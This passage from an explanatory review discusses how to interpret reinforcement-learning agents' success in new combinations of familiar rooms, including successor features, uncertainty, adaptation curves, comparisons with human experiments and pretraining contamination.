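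Agents sometimes reach an object by accident, so the results need a baseline. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object first in about 20% of episodes. In their mazes, reaching an object first 80% of the time therefore indicates a full preference for it. They also measured how long agents took to reach either object, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for a random one. An agent that chooses the unintended object and reaches it in about 4 steps can still navigate, but one that takes 96 may not be pursuing any goal.

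## What does sub-optimal behaviour in the new combination show?

An agent that opens the door in 55% of its episodes in switch/ice has neither clearly passed the test nor clearly failed it. To interpret the score, an experimenter needs several others. Here are some invented success rates for an agent that learned the training rooms one after another:

| Agent and room | Success |
|---|---|
| Tested agent in switch/ice, with no practice there | 0.55 |
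| Reference agent in switch/ice | 0.95 |
| Jointly trained agent in each neighbouring room | 0.90 |
| Tested agent in each neighbouring room, just before the test | 0.70 |
| Better of the two neighbouring rooms' policies, run in switch/ice | 0.40 |
| Random actions in switch/ice | 0.05 |

The reference agent scores 0.95, so the room is not too hard for this kind of agent. But an agent that hasn't practised there might not be able to match that score, because the reference agent may have learned things about switch/ice that can't be learned in the training rooms. The jointly trained agent scores 0.90 in the neighbouring rooms, so those are learnable too. The tested agent scores only 0.70 in them, so sequential training has probably hurt its performance, most likely through forgetting. The 0.40 makes it unlikely that the agent simply used one old policy throughout, and the 0.05 is how often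 the door opens by luck.

The tested agent falls 0.40 short of the reference agent. The 0.20 loss from forgetting (0.90 − 0.70) was measured in other rooms, so subtracting it from this gap doesn't give the loss from a failure to recombine. The effect of forgetting in switch/ice depends on how the agent's mistakes overlap. As a rough model, suppose the agent must stop on the ice and then press the switch, and manages each 70% of the time. If the two fail independently, an agent that recombines perfectly will succeed in 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of its episodes. If they always fail together, it will succeed in 0.70. The observed 0.55 lies between these figures, so the agent may have no trouble recombining.

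With both skills at 0.90, the same model gives 0.81 or 0.90. The weaker skills therefore lower the predicted performance by 0.32 on the first assumption and 0.20 on the second. They might not lower actual performance at all if the agent couldn't recombine the skills anyway, since better braking doesn't help an agent that never looks for the switch. Running the jointly trained agent in switch/ice measures more directly how much training the rooms in sequence reduces performance.

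Scores from different rooms may be in different units. Kirk and colleagues point out that the size of a generalisation gap may mean little if training and test rewards aren't comparable. One remedy is to rescale the scores so that a random agent gets 0 and a reference agent gets 1. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a simulated robot arm, using an untrained agent for 0 and a standard agent that had learned each task separately for 1. On this scale, the tested agent gets (0.55 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05) = 0.56 and the better neighbouring policy gets 0.39.

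### Reusing old policies

An agent can know everything about the components and still choose badly because of how it combines that knowledge. Barreto and colleagues' method makes this easy to see, because it comes with a proof of what the agent can achieve.

Their tasks share one environment and differ only in what earns reward. *Features* are numbers that describe what happens at each step, such as whether the agent picked up a red object or a green one. A task is a list of weights **w**, one per feature, and the reward is the features multiplied by the weights and added up. For each policy it learns, the agent also learns *successor features*, ψ. These are the total amounts of each feature it can expect if it takes a certain action now and follows that policy afterwards, with later amounts discounted. When the weights change, the agent can calculate what each old policy would earn without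 trying it:

value of action *a* in state *s* under policy *i* = ψᵢ(*s*, *a*) · **w**

At every step, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any of its old policies. Barreto and colleagues call this *generalised policy improvement*. They prove that if the values are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every old policy from every state. It can be better than all of them, because the agent can follow one policy in one part of the environment and another elsewhere.

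A second theorem limits how much the agent loses compared with the best possible policy:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance to the nearest old task + ε)

Here γ is the discount factor, φ_max is the largest length of the feature vector at any step, and ε is the largest error in the estimated values. The distance is between the new task's weights and those of the most similar old task. The theorem assumes that each old policy was optimal for its own task, that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, and that actions have the same effects in every task. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to rewards that the features can't express exactly.

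The assumption about actions rules out switch/ice because ice changes where a step takes the agent. Successor features learned on a dry floor are therefore wrong on ice. The guarantee covers new combinations of things to collect or avoid, but not new combinations of floors and devices.

Within those limits, the method works well. In one experiment, an agent collected objects in four rooms over 250 successive tasks, each of which gave the objects new values. Its average return was more than double that of an agent that reused old policies in a different way, and that agent's return was about twice that of one with no reuse. In the robot-arm experiment, the arm trained on four of 12 target positions and also got better at reaching the other eight.

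### The three exits

A small example shows what the guarantee leaves out. A room has three exits, each five steps from the agent, and each exit gives a different amount of two features. Ignoring the discount, the exits are worth:

| Exit | Features | Only the first feature counts | Only the second counts | Both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
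| C | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The agent trains on the first two rewards and learns one policy that leads to A and another that leads to B. Then both features count, with weights (1, 1). The agent correctly calculates that each old policy would earn 1. After any first step it considers, both policies lead to A or B, so no step has an estimated value above 1 and the agent never goes to C. If C were only one step away, the agent would go there, because successor features include the step the agent is about to take.

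The agent earns 1, about 71% of the 1.4 it could have earned. Both of its policies are optimal for their own rewards, and all its predictions are correct. The loss comes from choosing between old policies when the best plan is one it never learned. Psychologists have tested people on similar choices.

The theorem is little help here. With a discount factor of 0.9, it allows a loss of up to 2/(1 − 0.9) × 1 × 1 = 20, although the total reward at stake is only 1.4. It guarantees a loss below 0.4 only if the new weights are within 0.02 of an old task's weights.

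A better choice of training tasks would solve the problem. If the two weights add up to 1, C is worth 0.7 whatever the weights are, while A is worth the first weight and B the second, so C is the best exit whenever neither weight is above 0.7. An agent that had also trained with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would have a policy that leads to C, and would use it when both features count equally.

Alver and Precup (2021), in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates*, note that matching a set of weak policies may not be very useful, and look for conditions under which a few policies are enough. If the environment is deterministic and the agent can collect each feature without triggering the others, one policy per feature earns the highest possible total reward for any weights on the features. They train each policy to collect only its own feature by giving that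 feature a positive weight and the others negative weights. Exit C breaks their condition because it gives both features at once.

An agent could store an optimal policy for every set of weights, but the number of policies often grows exponentially with the number of features. In *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reduce the number by training another policy that changes the weights from one state to the next. If C lay between A and B, such an agent might reach C by heading for A at some steps and for B at others until it was next to C.

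### Planning a new route

An agent with a model of the room can predict where different sequences of steps would take it and compare the results under the new weights, so it doesn't need an old policy that leads to C. But the model has to be accurate, and the agent has to look far enough ahead.

*Multi-Step Generalized Policy Improvement by Leveraging Approximate Models* (Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues, 2023) combines planning with old policies. The agent plans a few steps ahead with a learned model, then uses its successor features to judge the states it would reach. In the room with three exits, planning four steps would be enough to find C, because the successor features cover the fifth step.

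Agents trained in a maze with three types of object, with one type rewarded at a time, and were then tested on 32 mixtures of the three rewards. Planning two steps before using the old policies worked as well as planning 20 steps without them. Planning further ahead makes the agent rely less on its old policies and more on its model, whose errors build up. When a simulated robot had to push a block, performance dipped slightly at intermediate planning lengths, probably because of this trade-off.

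A planner can do worse than other methods even in familiar surroundings. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang et al., 2025) compared a planner with five methods that learn policies directly, all trained on recorded movements without rewards. The planner did best in mazes with new layouts. But in a fixed pair of rooms joined by a door, it reached the goal in only 79.6% of trials, while the other methods reached it in 86% to 100%. So if a planner succeeds 80% of the time in a new layout, its failures may not be due to the layout being new.

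Sobal and colleagues also removed every recording in which the agent went through the door. The remaining recordings showed movement within each room but never a crossing between them. Success fell to 34.4% for the planner and to between 8% and 26% for four of the other five methods. The fifth, HILP, still succeeded every time. It learns to represent places so that the distance between any two matches the number of steps needed to travel between them. Since HILP had the same recordings, missing information can't fully explain why the others did so badly.

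### When the agent doesn't know which room it is in

In switch/ice, the agent may be missing information, because the training rooms don't determine how slippery the floor is near a switch. A sensible agent might take that uncertainty into account.

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) treats this as a problem of hidden information. Many possible environments fit the training data but differ at test time, and the agent can't tell which one it is in. The paper describes an imaginary problem, called an *epistemic POMDP*, in which each episode puts the agent into one of these environments, picked at random according to how probable it is given the training data. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is an environment where the agent can't see everything that matters, and "epistemic" means that the hidden part comes from the agent's lack of knowledge.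 The best policy for generalising is the one with the highest expected return in this problem.

For the door, imagine that the ice near the switch is equally likely to be like the ice in key/ice or much slicker. The agent could take these numbers of steps to open the door:

| Strategy | Familiar ice | Slicker ice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake as in key/ice | 16 | 60 | 38 |
| Brake very early | 30 | 20 | 25 |
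| Test the ice with a short slide, then choose | 19 | 23 | 21 |
| Already know the ice | 16 | 20 | 18 |

Only the first three strategies are available to an agent that has never been in the room, and the best of them is to test the ice. The reference agent has practised in switch/ice, so it has already learned which kind of ice is there. It will beat the tested agent by three steps on either kind of ice, even if the tested agent has made the best possible use of its training.

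Sometimes the best strategy is to hedge. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and one direction earns 1 while the other earns −2, but the agent has no idea which. Going either way earns −0.5 on average, so the agent does better to stand still and earn 0. An observer who knows the right direction would think the agent had failed. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues prove that the best policy under uncertainty can be sub-optimal in every environment the agent might be in.

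They also prove that a policy can be optimal in almost all the possible environments and still do worse on average than random actions. Ghosh (2021), in an article also called *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, describes a game that shows how. An agent sees an image and guesses its label until it gets it right, losing one point for every wrong guess. With ten labels and a limit of 1,000 guesses, an agent that guesses right the first time for 98% of images but always repeats the same guess loses 1,000 points on each of the other 2%, or 20 points per image on average. Random guessing loses about 9 points per image, and an agent that rules out each wrong label before guessing again loses about 0.1.

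The agent needs a memory within the episode to rule out labels or to use the result of a short slide. Ghosh points out that standard training doesn't encourage such behaviour. An agent that has mastered its training rooms gains nothing by testing the floor there. Uncertainty is therefore a poor explanation for sub-optimal behaviour in most trained agents. If an ordinary agent stops in the middle of switch/ice, it is more likely stuck than hedging.

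An experimenter can check whether the agent is testing the ice or is stuck by changing what it finds out. An agent that is testing the ice will brake earlier after a long slide than after a short one, whereas a stuck agent's behaviour won't depend on the slide. If the agent's inputs can include the type of ice, supplying it should also make an agent that was testing the ice go straight to the switch.

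### Time, sight and movement

The agent that tests the ice needs 19 steps on familiar ice, and the reference agent needs 16. If episodes end after 18 steps, the first agent scores 0% and the second 100%. If they end after 25, both score 100%. Experimenters can avoid relying on a single arbitrary time limit by recording how long each success takes and reporting the success rate at several limits.

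Sobal and colleagues counted a trial in their two rooms as a success if the agent came within 1.4 pixels of the goal in at most 200 steps, in an image 64 pixels wide. This can be too strict, since an agent that got through the door but stopped two pixels from the goal would have failed. Other measures are too lenient. Alver and Precup note that their total reward can't be used to distinguish an agent that collects everything quickly from one that does so slowly.

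Poor perception can also lower the score. Frost or glare may make the switch harder to see in an icy room, and the agent may fail to press it for that reason alone. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) tests such causes separately. In some tests, the agent's observations contain random noise or occasionally go blank. In others, the observations are normal but actions have different effects. In the door example, an experimenter could test for this by putting frost on the switch in switch/dry, where the floor still gives good grip, or by giving the agent the exact position of the switch in switch/ice.

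Movement is another possible cause, especially for robots. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Representation Alignment*, tested a robot arm on tasks that were new as a whole but consisted of familiar steps. With spoken-language-style instructions rather than a picture of the goal, their method gave these results:

| Instruction | Success |
|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 0.80 |
| Take the item out of the drawer | 0.60 |
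| Put the spoons on the plates | 0.80 |
| Put the spoons on the towels | 1.00 |

The robot failed to open the drawer in a fifth of its attempts, so some failures to take the item out may have had nothing to do with combining steps. Most of these figures are also uncertain by about 0.1 to 0.2, which is too much to reliably distinguish 0.60 from 0.80. Comparing methods on the same task is more informative. Given the same instruction, three of the four other methods never took the item out, and the fourth succeeded in 20% of attempts.

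In switch/ice, the experimenter can start some episodes with the agent standing still in front of the switch. If the agent often fails from there, the problem is pressing a switch on a slippery floor. If it nearly always succeeds, the problem comes earlier, in braking or in finding the switch.

### What practice adds

*Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) warns that a small number of training rooms may not provide enough information for a good first attempt. The agent may still get that information quickly through practice. To find out, the experimenter can let a copy of the agent practise in switch/ice after the zero-shot test and plot an *adaptation curve*, which shows its success against the amount of practice.

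Two agents with the same zero-shot score can have very different curves:

| Practice episodes in switch/ice | First agent | Second agent | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The first agent was probably missing something simple, such as how far it slides near the switch. The second may have had to learn a new movement or lose an old habit. Both learned faster than the beginner, so their earlier training helped. A third agent, trained only in key/dry, would show how much of that advantage came from general skills such as walking around a room.

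Slow learning is just as hard to interpret. An agent that keeps going to the corner where the key used to be will rarely press the switch, so it gets almost no reward to learn from, even if it can brake well in front of one. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that there may be a trade-off between doing well immediately and continuing to learn well, so the agent with the best zero-shot score may not have the best learning curve.

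Learning curves are most useful where there is no guarantee about the agent's first attempt. Alver and Precup gave agents tasks whose reward was not a weighted sum of the features, so their proof no longer applied. Agents that started with one policy per feature still learned these tasks better than agents that started with other sets of policies. The old policies therefore helped the agents learn, but neither this result nor the first agent's 0.90 after 20 episodes shows that the agents could have combined their old policies correctly without practice.

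### When is partial success partial recombination?

The agent's 0.55 in switch/ice is higher than the 0.40 of the better neighbouring policy, so it may seem that the agent must have recombined at least some of what it knew. But it could also have picked a different old policy for each layout of the room. Suppose there are 100 layouts, and the agent and both neighbouring policies try each one once:

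| Layouts | Number | Successes of an agent that picks an old policy | Successes of an agent that recombines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The switch/dry policy works | 40 | 40 | 22 |
| Only the key/ice policy works | 15 | 15 | 8 |
| Neither works | 45 | 0 | 25 |
| **Total** | **100** | **55** | **55** |

Each agent succeeds in 55 layouts. The agent in the third column succeeds only in layouts that one of its old policies could have completed alone. The agent in the last column succeeds in 25 layouts where both old policies fail, and those successes are the evidence of recombination. If luck affects the outcome, each layout needs several attempts, because an old policy that fails once might succeed on the next try.

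A score's distance from the maximum is a poor measure of how much the agent recombined. The agent in the room with three exits earned 71% of the maximum by following a single old policy, while an agent with a memorisation leak may earn less even though it recombines correctly.

Recordings of the agent's behaviour can show what the final score leaves out. The experimenter can note separately whether the agent braked early, then turned towards the switch, and then pressed it. An agent that does all three in the same episode has used something it learned in each of the neighbouring rooms. One that brakes well on the ice in front of the switch but then looks for a key has reused what it learned about ice, even if it never opens the door.

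## What do people do in the same tests?

In the room with three exits, an agent that compares its old policies goes to A or B, while one that plans a new route goes to C, which is worth more. Psychologists have given people similar choices to find out which strategy they use.

### Choices that reveal a strategy

Tomov, Schulz and Gershman (2021), in *Multi-task reinforcement learning in humans*, gave people two-step tasks. According to the review *Predictive representations* (2024), the steps led to the same places in every task, but each task put different weights on the features found there. Participants saw the weights before each trial. After training on several sets of weights, they had a single trial with a new set.

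The researchers designed the tasks so that different strategies would lead to different choices on that trial. If the best option had also been the best old policy, they couldn't have told whether a participant who chose it had planned the route or reused the old policy. A sub-optimal choice can therefore reveal more about a participant's strategy than an optimal one.

Across several experiments, participants tended to follow whichever old policy did better under the new weights, even when a better option was available. Generalised policy improvement, which picks the old policy with the highest value in the new task, predicts this choice. According to the review, neither planning with a model nor repeating previously rewarded actions could explain it. *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* (Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues, 2025) notes that a minority of participants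 seemed to use another strategy, estimating an option's value from its value in tasks with similar weights.

Hall-McMaster and colleagues ran a follow-up with 38 people in a brain scanner. Participants chose one of four cities, which held different numbers of three kinds of gem. The price of each gem changed between tasks and could be negative. There were four sets of prices in training and four in the test, where participants got no feedback. The table shows the profit for three of the eight sets:

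| City | Gems | Training prices (1, −1, 0) | Training prices (−1, 1, 0) | Test prices (2, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120, 50, 110 | 70 | −70 | 80 |
| B | 60, 200, 20 | −140 | 140 | −100 |
| C | 140, 150, 40 | −10 | 10 | 90 |
| D | 90, 80, 190 | 10 | −10 | −90 |

City A or B was best for every set of training prices, and C or D was best for every set of test prices. With the test prices shown, a planner who remembers all the gems picks C. Someone who compares only the cities that were best in training picks A. Someone who repeats old choices regardless of the prices picks A or B.

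Participants chose A or B in 68.8% of test trials, compared with 50% by chance. When they did, they picked the better of the two 92.9% of the time, so they were not just repeating old choices. They averaged 147 points per test trial. Always picking the better of A and B would have earned them 165, always picking the best city 180, and choosing at random about 77.

The evidence against planning is weaker. Participants with less accurate memories of the gems in C and D reused old choices more, so some may have been planning with a poor memory. The best city was also worth only 10 to 20 points more than the better old one, so participants had little reason to look for it. For one of the four sets of test prices, choices split evenly between these two cities.

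The brain scans gave mixed support. A classifier trained on activity in visual areas gave the better old city an average probability of 28% during test trials, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Another classifier found no sign of the gem numbers that participants would need to calculate a city's value.

### New rewards, new routes

These experiments change what is worth collecting, whereas ice changes where an action leads. The review describes an experiment by Momennejad and colleagues (2017) that compared the two kinds of change. People learned two sequences, each leading from a starting picture through a middle picture to a reward, which was $10 in one sequence and $1 in the other. They then relearned only the later part of each sequence. For some people the two rewards had swapped, and for others each middle picture now led to the other's ending. In both cases, the starting picture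 that originally led to $1 had become the better choice.

A planner would adapt equally well to both changes. An agent that stores where each start eventually leads would adapt only to the swapped rewards, because it never revisited the starts. People adapted to both changes, but better to the swapped rewards. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine planning with stored predictions.

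In *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems*, Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2025) suggest another reason people reuse old solutions: while learning one task, they also imagine doing other tasks nearby and remember how to do them. In experiments with 100 people each, participants learned to reach objects in a maze and then had to reach a new object. In one experiment, a shortcut opened before the test. The new object was 55 steps away by the shortcut and 61 by a route that partly followed an old path. People partly followed the old path 62.8% of the time.

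A model with successor features reached the object in under 8% of trials, because getting there required steps off the paths it had learned. The imagined-practice model nearly always reached the object, but followed the old path 99.5% of the time. A planner that explored one route at a time followed the old path 39% of the time, closer to the human figure.

Response times fit imagined practice better than planning at the time of the move. People made their first move slightly faster from a familiar place 56 steps from the goal than from an unfamiliar place 44 steps away, although planning the longer route should take longer. They may also have needed time to work out where they were in the unfamiliar place.

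### One bundle or two parts?

People may also fail to recombine two things because training suggested that they belong together. *Generalizing to generalize* (Franklin and Frank, 2020) tested this with a task much like the door rooms. Participants moved a circle around a six-by-six grid to one of several labelled goals. In each context, marked by a colour, they had to learn which keys moved the circle and which goal earned a reward. The keys correspond to the floor, which determines how to move, and the rewarded goal corresponds to the opening device, which determines where to go.

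A learner can transfer these two pieces of knowledge separately or together. Franklin and Frank compare this to music: someone who knows a song on the piano can play it on a guitar only if they know the song separately from the finger movements. Separate transfer works better when keys and goals vary independently, because the learner can use everything it knows about goals, whatever keys it learned them with. When certain keys usually go with a certain goal, a learner that transfers both together can use the keys to predict the goal, which separate transfer doesn't allow. But learning them together takes more experience, and the learner has to start again when only one of the two fits the new task.

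Neither strategy is best everywhere. *Compositional clustering in task structure learning* (2018), Franklin and Frank's earlier modelling paper, therefore proposed a learner that weighs the two strategies by how well each has predicted events so far. The 2020 experiments tested whether people do the same, by varying how much the keys revealed about the goal. In the table, 0 means the keys gave no information about the goal and 1 means they determined it.

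| Experiment | People | Information in training | Transfer in new contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 129 | 1.0 | bundled |
| 2 | 114 | 0.16 | separate |
| 3 | 115 | 0.3 | some of each |

During training in experiment 1, each set of keys always went with the same goal, as in the two opposite door rooms. Some participants then saw new contexts with the same pairings, and others saw contexts with the pairings switched. The participants with switched pairings chose the correct goal less often.

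In experiment 2, goal A was correct in three of the seven training contexts. But with the rarer set of keys, A and B had each been correct once, so a bundled learner would not prefer A with those keys. Participants still did better with A than with B. On the first trial of a new context, they chose A 31% of the time, slightly above the 25% expected by chance.

The same experiment tested a combination held out of training. Goals C and D had each been correct in one training context, but only D had been paired with the more common keys. Participants did no worse when C was paired with those keys than when D was. In experiment 3, a similar new pairing lowered accuracy, though the 95% interval for the effect barely excluded zero.

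People can thus fail to recombine because they made a reasonable inference. If every icy room so far has contained a key, a person entering another icy room in the dark should look for a key. In Franklin and Frank's task, nothing showed which goal was correct in a new context, so participants had to guess and learn from the reward. Looking for a key is less reasonable for an agent that can see a switch in switch/ice.

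The three experiments also differed in difficulty. Experiment 2 had the most contexts and goals, and Franklin and Frank acknowledge that people may switch to separate transfer when they can't remember all the pairings. Even so, people sometimes generalised when it didn't help them. In experiments 2 and 3, simulated learners that treated every context as new earned more than those that generalised.

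*Decomposing dynamical subprocesses for compositional generalization* reports further evidence of separate transfer. In a sequence-learning task, people split what they experienced into parts and recombined them in similar tasks.

### The order of the examples

In *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization*, Dekker, Otto and Summerfield (2022) tested how the choice and order of training examples affect how people generalize. Their 605 participants saw a coloured shape and had to drag a pirate to the matching place in a circular arena. In the "grid" version, one feature determined the horizontal position and the other the vertical. In the "polar" version, one determined the distance from the centre and the other the angle.

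Combining five colours with five shapes gave 25 cues. In each of 14 blocks, participants practised nine cues with feedback, then placed the other 16 without it. For some participants, the nine cues were one row and one column of the colour-shape table. Nine is the fewest connected cells that can cover every row and column of a five-by-five grid. For others, the nine cues were the table's two diagonals.

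The diagonals also make nine cells, but these fall into three groups that share no colour or shape with one another. Even a participant who assumes that the effects of colour and shape add up can't work out the other 16 positions from these cells without also discovering that each feature controls only one direction.

The groups differed in both the cues they practised and the order, so Dekker and colleagues ran a second experiment in which everyone practised a row and a column. Some people finished the row or the column before starting the other, while the rest saw the nine cues shuffled. The table shows the share of people and networks whose placements in the last seven blocks fitted the correct positions better than random ones.

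| Practice cues | Version | People | Plain networks | Gated networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row and column in turn | grid | 74% | 0% | 83% |
| Diagonals in turn | grid | 34% | 39% | 52% |
| Row and column in turn | polar | 84% | 0% | 90% |
| Diagonals in turn | polar | 70% | 0% | 14% |
| *Second experiment:* row and column in turn | grid | 81% | 2% | 81% |
| Row and column shuffled | grid | 60% | 0% | 75% |
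| Row and column in turn | polar | 92% | 21% | 84% |
| Row and column shuffled | polar | 80% | 23% | 72% |

Practising the row and column in turn helped people in both versions, although in the polar version the difference was clear only on a finer measure of accuracy. The plain networks learned the nine practice cues but usually failed on the rest, because many different rules fit those nine. They matched people only with the grid diagonals.

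The gated networks had an extra mechanism that opened a connection when an input and an output changed together from one trial to the next. For example, if only the colour and the horizontal position change, the network links the two. Grouping the cues makes these joint changes easier to detect. The gated networks reproduced most of the human pattern, but did much worse than people with the polar diagonals.

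Many participants seemed to learn one feature at a time. For 38% of them, the best-fitting account of their errors included a stage where they used only colour or only shape.

Grouped practice helped participants, while agents often do worse when they learn environments one after another. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because participants finished the whole row and column within nine trials and returned to both in every block, so they never had to remember either for long without practice. The result is evidence for putting related examples next to each other, but it doesn't show that long separate training stages help.

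A later paper, *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, attributes this benefit of grouping to learning that infers a rule from recent examples without changing a network's weights. Order also mattered in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, where 165 people learned how one object changes another. People whose examples started with a simpler rule and built up to the full one matched the full rule in 44.7% of new cases, compared with 22.6% for those who saw a "deconstruct" sequence. A second experiment with another 165 people replicated the main results.

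### Practising how to combine

A network can also learn to recombine by practising on many small tasks. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) compared such a network with 25 people. Participants saw 14 instructions in an invented language, each paired with a row of coloured circles that showed its meaning. For example, "dax" might mean a red circle, and "fep" might mean "repeat the previous word's circle three times". Participants then had to translate ten new instructions while the examples stayed on the screen.

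The network was a small transformer trained on 100,000 such tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar. Its weights were fixed during the test, and it received the same 14 examples as the people.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| All new instructions | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Answers longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that gave every word exactly one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |

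The close match in the first row is less impressive than it looks. Lake and Baroni deliberately included human-like mistakes in the network's training answers, at about the rate people made them. The 82.4% comes from sampling the network's answers in proportion to their probability. When the network always gave its most probable answer, it got everything right. These figures also come from the most systematic of ten training runs.

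A program that was given the correct grammar and made mistakes based on human biases predicted people's answers as well as the standard network did. The comparison therefore shows that the network can behave like people in this task, but not that people learn the way it does.

The benefit of the practice is clearer on SCAN. A version of the network trained for that benchmark made errors on 0.22% of the new "jump" commands, compared with 99.27% for the same kind of network with ordinary training. But it failed every command in SCAN's test of longer sequences, so this ability seems limited to what the network practised. Willkomm and colleagues later found a similar limit.

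### What people bring with them

The people in this study had only 14 examples of the language, but they had a lifetime of experience with other languages. Lake and Baroni measured some of the effects of that experience by asking 29 other people to guess the meanings of seven invented instructions without any examples. Seventeen answered with one circle for each word, in the same order as the words, and used a different colour for each new word. The network had to get such assumptions from its training. Comparing its 100,000 tasks with a person's 14 examples therefore doesn't show which learns faster.

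Dekker and colleagues also measured participants' prior assumptions by asking them to arrange the cues by similarity before the main task. Of the 476 participants, 266 made something like a grid, and they later did better in the grid version. But order still affected them, so prior assumptions alone don't explain the effect of order.

Experimenters can make specific knowledge useless by using arbitrary keys or invented words, but people still know that keys usually do the same thing each time and that words have meanings. Participants also receive instructions. For example, Hall-McMaster and colleagues first told them how gems and prices determined the profit and gave them practice with other gems. An agent trained from scratch would have to learn all this from rewards. Even if it were given the formula, it would still lack a person's experience of shopping.

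The choice of participants also affects the human success rate. Dekker and colleagues left out 127 people who learned the practice cues poorly, and 72% of the other 478 placed the new cues better than chance. Counting the excluded people as failures would lower this to 57%, still far above the plain networks' 11%.

Comparing patterns across conditions avoids some of these problems. If grouping the examples helps people but not a network, the difference can't be due only to people being better at the task in general. Prior knowledge can still affect the pattern, because someone who already expects colour and position to be related may benefit more from seeing them change together.

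An experimenter can give copies of a trained agent different tests, or retrain the agent from the same starting weights with the examples in another order. A person can see a combination for the first time only once, and can't unlearn what they learned from one order before trying another. Studies of people therefore have to compare different groups or give the same people new material each time.

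## Can pretrained agents be tested this way?

An agent that starts with random weights has learned only from the rooms its experimenter put it in. Many current agents instead start from a network already trained on web text, video or recordings of other robots. Suppose such an agent trains in the three door rooms and then opens the door in switch/ice at the first attempt. Its pretraining videos may have shown people crossing a frozen porch to press a doorbell, in which case the combination wasn't entirely new to it. The experimenter usually can't check, because the data are vast and often not public. The same doubt applies to the household agents in EmbodiedCLBench, since their language models must have been trained on plenty of text about kitchens.

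### Hedgehogs and invented words

*Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* (Kim, Linzen and Smolensky, 2022) gave an early demonstration of the problem. It used COGS, a dataset in which a model turns English sentences into logical formulas. Some words appear in only one position in the training set. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as part of the subject in training, and the test then puts it in the object, as in "The cat saw the hedgehog". That combination is new to a network trained on COGS alone. But T5 had already been trained on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, which almost certainly included "hedgehog" in both positions.

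Kim and colleagues compare this to a famous test of children's grammar. A child who has seen one "wug" and calls two of them "wugs" must know something about plurals, because the word is invented. If the word were "slug", the child might just remember having heard "slugs".

They therefore replaced the controlled words with either new symbols added to T5's vocabulary or strings, such as "bahufowu", that they had checked did not appear in its pretraining text. They also tested the same words in the position T5 had seen in training, to measure how hard the words themselves were.

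| Controlled words | Accuracy in a new position | Accuracy in the familiar position |
|---|---|---|
| Real words | 96% | 97% |
| Invented strings | 74% to 80% | 70% to 78% |
| New symbols with random starting embeddings | 37% | 79% |
| New symbols with average starting embeddings | 7% | 38% |

On the full test, which also includes new sentence structures, accuracy fell from 83% with real words to 64–69% with strings, and to 32% or 6% with symbols. Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overestimated how well pretrained models generalise.

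The right-hand column complicates this conclusion, because T5 did no worse with invented strings in the new position than in the familiar one. Its lower score on them therefore seems to come from the unfamiliar words, not from trouble combining them. T5 may do better with real words because it had seen them more often, whether or not in the tested position. Only the new symbols caused a large additional drop in score in the new position.

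When Sun and colleagues replaced words with made-up strings, only the pretrained models lost much accuracy.

### New to the model, or new to its last training stage?

One could reply to Kim and colleagues that translating sentences into formulas is a different task from pretraining, so an experimenter only needs to control the final training stage. They answer that controlling only this stage tests whether a model can adapt to a task in which some words appear in new places, but not whether it can interpret a combination it has never seen.

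If switch/ice occurred nowhere in an agent's training, success on it is evidence that the agent can recombine what it knows. If switch/ice was missing only from the last stage, success supports the narrower claim that the agent can use what it learned in that stage in combinations the stage left out. That may be all a robot builder needs to know, since it means collecting fewer demonstrations. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) explicitly adopts this second definition. The demonstrations used to adapt its robots contain every skill in the test but not the tested combination.

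When we don't know what an agent saw in pretraining, its successes on held-out combinations are more doubtful than its failures, because earlier exposure to a combination should normally help. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) relies on a similar argument. The test combinations may not have been new to its pretrained language models, so the paper also reports how the models did on a random split of the data. They did much better there than on the held-out combinations. If pretraining had made the held-out combinations as familiar as those in the random split, the gap should have been small.

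### Pairs of online services

*CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on new pairs of familiar environments. Each environment is a simulated online service, such as flight booking or restaurant reservations, with its own database and tools. A task that combines several might require the agent to book a table near the hotel for a time after the flight lands.

The agents were three sizes of Qwen3, an open pretrained model. They first learned to imitate solutions to tasks that used a single service, then trained with reinforcement learning on tasks that combined two or more. The test had 150 tasks from 30 pairs of services that had appeared together in training, and 150 from 30 pairs that had not, even as part of a larger task. An agent succeeded only if it met every requirement of a task. The table gives the gain in success rate over the same model before this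 training, in percentage points.

| Model size | Seen pairs | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | +6.7 | +5.3 |
| 4 billion | +30.0 | +24.0 |
| 8 billion | +28.0 | +16.0 |

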